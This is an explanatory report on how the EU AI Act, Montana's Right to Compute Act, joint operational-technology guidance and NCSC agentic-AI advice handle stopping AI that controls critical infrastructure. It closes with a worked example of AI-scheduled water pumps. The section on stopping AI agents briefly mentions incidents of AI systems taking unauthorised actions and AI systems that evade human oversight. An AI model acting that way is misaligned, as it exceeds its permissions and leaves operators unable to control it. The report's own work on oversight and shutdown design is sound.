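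It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is a "safety component". The act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, but its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. An AI that schedules pumps to save electricity could meet the definition, because a bad schedule might leave a hospital without water. It doesn't fit the preamble's description well, because its purpose isn't to protect the infrastructure or people.

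The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) should help operators with such cases, but the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned another round of feedback before adopting them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The examples in the guidelines are not exhaustive and may change, according to the Commission's web page presenting them, *Draft guidelines high risk*.

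#### Override and suspension

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The person in charge must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias.

As with the water tank, a safe stop for the AI may not be safe for the process. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way for a provider to make its system robust.

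Article 26 requires the "deployer", here the operator, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. At Yokkaichi, staff were unsure whether they had the authority to stop the AI and phoned a colleague to ask.

An operator that has reason to think the system may endanger health or safety, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This is the closest the act comes to an entry criterion, but it includes no numerical threshold, and an operator may have reason to act only after a fast process has gone wrong. Article 26 also doesn't require the operator to have a backup ready to run the process during the suspension. The operator must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious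 incident, but the act sets no minimum level of service.

#### When the duties apply

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

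According to the European Parliament's summary, the delay gives time for the necessary standards and support measures to be in place. A provider that follows harmonised standards can presume that its system meets the corresponding parts of the act. Without such standards, a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a particular stop button is good enough.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* places the change in a new Article 6(1a), which applies from 2 August 2028. The article's number and starting date suggest that it concerns AI in regulated products, so it may not settle whether a pump scheduler counts as a safety component.

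Some systems may remain exempt from the duties for much longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies a grace period for existing systems. In general, a system on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the act sets stricter rules for systems meant for public authorities. A private water company that installs its scheduler in 2026 might therefore run it for years without a legal duty to have a stop button. That would depend largely on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

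### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's act mainly limits how far government may restrict people's ownership and use of computers. One section covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. The act does not require a way to shut such systems down, although it is commonly described as doing so. The legislature removed that requirement from an earlier version of the bill before passing it.

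An amended version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) contains both the deleted wording and its replacement. The enacted section appears in the Montana Code Annotated as *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

| | Earlier wording | Enacted section 2-10-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility | Only "critical" AI systems that do so |
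| Disabling the AI | Operator must be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Effects of a full shutdown | Operator must consider disruption to the infrastructure, as appropriate | No duty |
| Fallback | A fallback mechanism, with a plan for continuing operations without the AI | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback; operator reviews and tests it every year | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework; no test |

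The amended bill's formatting may have helped the mistake spread. Plain-text copies lose the strike-through marks, so their title includes the phrase "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy".

#### What the policy has to contain

Under the act, the operator develops the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline. The operator can consider the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (which the act cites as "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a slip), or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The act specifies no penalty for an operator without a policy.

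NIST's framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system that isn't performing as intended, so an operator that follows it closely would have much of what the legislature deleted. But the act only requires the operator to consider the framework. Its policy could therefore describe the risks of an AI pump scheduler without including a way to turn it off.

The section on critical AI in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) may not cover a pump scheduler. The final text of the bill defines critical AI as a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but doesn't define that phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. If a Montana court read it the same way, the section would cover hardly any AI that controls equipment. But a court could also decide that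 cutting off a town's water is consequential in the ordinary sense of the word.

#### A less visible change

The amendment also affects what other public bodies in Montana can require. Under the act, a government restriction on the private use of computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. One such interest in the earlier wording was ensuring that an AI-controlled infrastructure facility could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted wording replaces this with ensuring only that the facility develops a risk management policy.

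The list is open-ended, so a county could still argue that a mandatory stop button serves a compelling interest. But the county would have to make that case itself, because the legislature removed the wording that would have made the argument easy.

#### The case for each version

The bill's preamble credits computing with economic growth and warns that restrictions may infringe property rights and free expression. It also acknowledges that industry leaders worry about risks to public health and safety. It doesn't explain why the legislature dropped the shutdown duty.

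A reasonable argument for flexibility is that "human control" is the wrong fallback for a process people can't run fast enough by hand, and the deleted wording made no exception for such processes. An operator with a federal emergency plan might also have to duplicate its work.

The annual test is easier to defend. Facebook's emergency network and the 737 MAX's manual trim wheel were both meant as fallbacks, and both failed when people needed them. An annual test gives an operator a chance to find such a problem before an emergency, which a written policy alone does not. The legislature could have kept the test and let each operator choose between automatic and manual fallback.

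### Joint guidance on operational technology

The most detailed advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents in operational technology, and imposes no requirements, according to its disclaimer.

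The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. They also say every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. This guidance allows for an automatic fallback more clearly than Montana's deleted wording on "human control" did.

The agencies also recommend limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

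#### AI that arrives inside other equipment

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may have AI in its plant without having chosen it. The agencies advise operators to list every AI component and the components that rely on it, and to require suppliers to disclose what AI they have embedded and where any models are hosted.

The contract should specify when AI features can be turned on or off, "with control given to the operator". It should also require the supplier to report any sign that the AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product works on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, because the supplier, or a government that gives it orders, could remotely stop an AI that depends on that connection.

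#### Failing gracefully

Section 4.2, on failsafe mechanisms, states that the AI should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". The agencies note that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, so operators should add these failure states to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Their incident plans need steps for attacks on the AI as well as ordinary breakdowns.

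If the existing procedures also cover AI failures, a shift operator who knows what to do when a pump controller fails can follow the same steps when the AI fails, instead of looking for a separate AI document.

The guidance gives no figures for any of this. Its worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example includes specific success measures, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits network load to 80%, but it has no threshold at which staff should stop relying on the predictions. A sample threshold would have shown operators how to work out their own, though one set of figures couldn't suit every plant. The guidance also has no criterion for when the AI may resume control.

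### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent can keep acting through several connections at once, so turning it off may take more than one step. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the nine agencies, published interim advice on this on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

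Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping its software may not be enough, so they should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its link to the underlying model. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires and its own identity, separate from any human user's, so that organisations can withdraw its access without locking out staff.

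The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for an agent and monitoring high-risk agents in real time. Its earlier guidance, from May, made some similar recommendations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that, before deploying an agent, organisations should decide who can stop it, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who reviews incidents.

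The August advice is for organisations that build environments for autonomous agents in general, and an immediate halt suits an office system better than a physical process. Halting an agent halfway through starting six pumps in sequence leaves three running and three stopped. An infrastructure operator can follow the advice safely only if another controller takes over the equipment at the same moment.

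The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-authored, encourages organisations to consider alternatives to AI agents that may carry less risk.

The UK government may go beyond advice. In October 2026, it said it would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect utilities and hospitals from emerging risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. The government will also examine how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses.

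### What each text leaves out

| Text | Entry criterion | Service floor | Operator authority | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Reason to think the system presents a risk; no figures | Not given | Trained people with authority to override or stop the system | Not given |
| Montana, section 2-10-205 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Joint guidance, voluntary | Thresholds that the operator sets | No disruption to critical operations; no minimum given | Operator controls the supplier's AI features | Not given |
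| NCSC advice, voluntary | An incident that someone detects or reports | Not given | Named people, able to halt an agent immediately | Not given |

All the texts except Montana's cover who can stop the AI, but none covers when it may start again. The criteria published by companies that run AI in cooling systems and chemical plants follow much the same pattern. ERCOT's rules for power emergencies give figures for both entering and leaving an emergency, and they come from an industry that has dealt with the same kind of emergency for decades.

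### A water utility with AI-scheduled pumps

Suppose a utility pumps treated water up to a reservoir that supplies a town. Every hour, an AI system sends the pump controller a 24-hour schedule that runs the pumps when electricity is cheap. The reservoir holds 6,000 m³. The utility wants to keep at least 2,000 m³ for the hospital and firefighting, and the town uses up to 600 m³ an hour.

In the EU, the utility would first have to decide whether the scheduler is a safety component. If the same software also stopped the pumps when it detected a dangerous pressure, it would almost certainly be one. If it only saves electricity, the utility could argue either way and should write down its reasons. In Montana, the utility would need at most a risk management policy. The rest of this example follows the stricter texts, because the town needs water whichever law applies.

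| The procedure must contain | Based on | Left to the utility |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for leaving AI control | Joint guidance | The reservoir level and forecast error that trigger it |
| A way to stop the AI safely | AI Act, joint guidance, NCSC | What the pumps do next |
| Named people who may use it | AI Act, NCSC | Whether they must ask anyone first |
| A fallback without AI | Joint guidance | Automatic or manual, and how long it must last |
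| Minimum supply | None of these texts | The 2,000 m³ reserve, and who gets water first |
| Conditions for returning to AI control | None of these texts | Everything |

Ordinary water-supply law or the utility's licence may already set a minimum supply or pressure. If so, the emergency procedure should use that figure.

#### Setting the threshold

The worst case for the reserve is a schedule that leaves every pump off at peak demand. Suppose the software checks the reservoir every 15 minutes, the operator needs 30 minutes to decide, the switch to conventional rules takes 5 minutes, and the pumps need 10 minutes to start. That makes an hour, in which the town uses 600 m³, so the utility has to act when the reservoir falls to:

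2,000 + 600 = 2,600 m³

The AI's schedules also need a minimum reservoir volume. Without one, the AI might schedule a drop to 2,500 m³ on an ordinary day and trigger an override. A minimum of 3,000 m³ would leave some room between normal operation and the override threshold.

These figures assume that the automatic fallback is available. If the controller that runs the conventional rules is out of service, a technician has to drive to the pumping station, which takes an hour instead of the 5 minutes needed for the switch. The override then takes 115 minutes and uses 1,150 m³, so the threshold rises to 3,150 m³, which is above the level the AI may plan for. The utility should therefore tighten the AI's limit whenever the fallback is unavailable, even if the AI is working perfectly.

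It can also set a threshold for the AI's performance, such as a large error in the demand forecast. The joint guidance advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the AI produces a bad schedule on two days a year. An alarm that catches both but also goes off on 3% of the other days will go off about 13 times a year, and about 11 of those alarms will be false. An alarm like that should only prompt an operator to check the next schedule before the pumps follow it.

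#### Stopping the schedule as well as the AI

If the operator turns off the AI at 6 p.m., the pump controller still holds a schedule that runs until the next evening. The stop button therefore has to delete that schedule and switch the pumps to conventional rules. The operator should then confirm that the pumps have responded.

If the scheduler is an AI agent, the utility also needs to block its network access and its link to the model, as the NCSC advises. The utility should check in advance that these cuts don't disconnect the remote pump controls that staff would use afterwards. If the AI came with the pump controller, the contract should let the utility turn the AI off without losing the rest of the controller, and should prevent software updates from turning the AI back on.

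#### Who acts at night

Article 26 of the EU AI Act would require the people who oversee the AI to have the authority to do so, but the utility decides what that authority covers during a night shift. As in the tank example, the shift operator should be able to stop the AI without asking anyone. If the operator spent an extra 30 minutes trying to reach a manager at peak demand, the town would use another 300 m³ from the reserve.

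The utility should test this with the staff who would carry it out. A yearly drill, as in Montana's deleted wording, could start at 3,000 m³ with one person on shift. It would show whether the 30 minutes allowed for the decision is realistic.

#### Returning to AI control

Because the utility has no text to follow here, it could require engineers to find the cause and then let the AI produce schedules for a week without controlling the pumps. The engineers would compare each schedule with the town's actual demand and calculate how low the reservoir would have gone. If the reservoir would have stayed above 3,000 m³ throughout, the duty manager could approve returning the AI to pump control.

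The NCSC suggests running early experiments with agents during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The utility could bring its scheduler back the same way. For the first few days, the AI would run the pumps during the day and the conventional rules would run them at night. This would reduce the saving, since electricity is usually cheapest at night.
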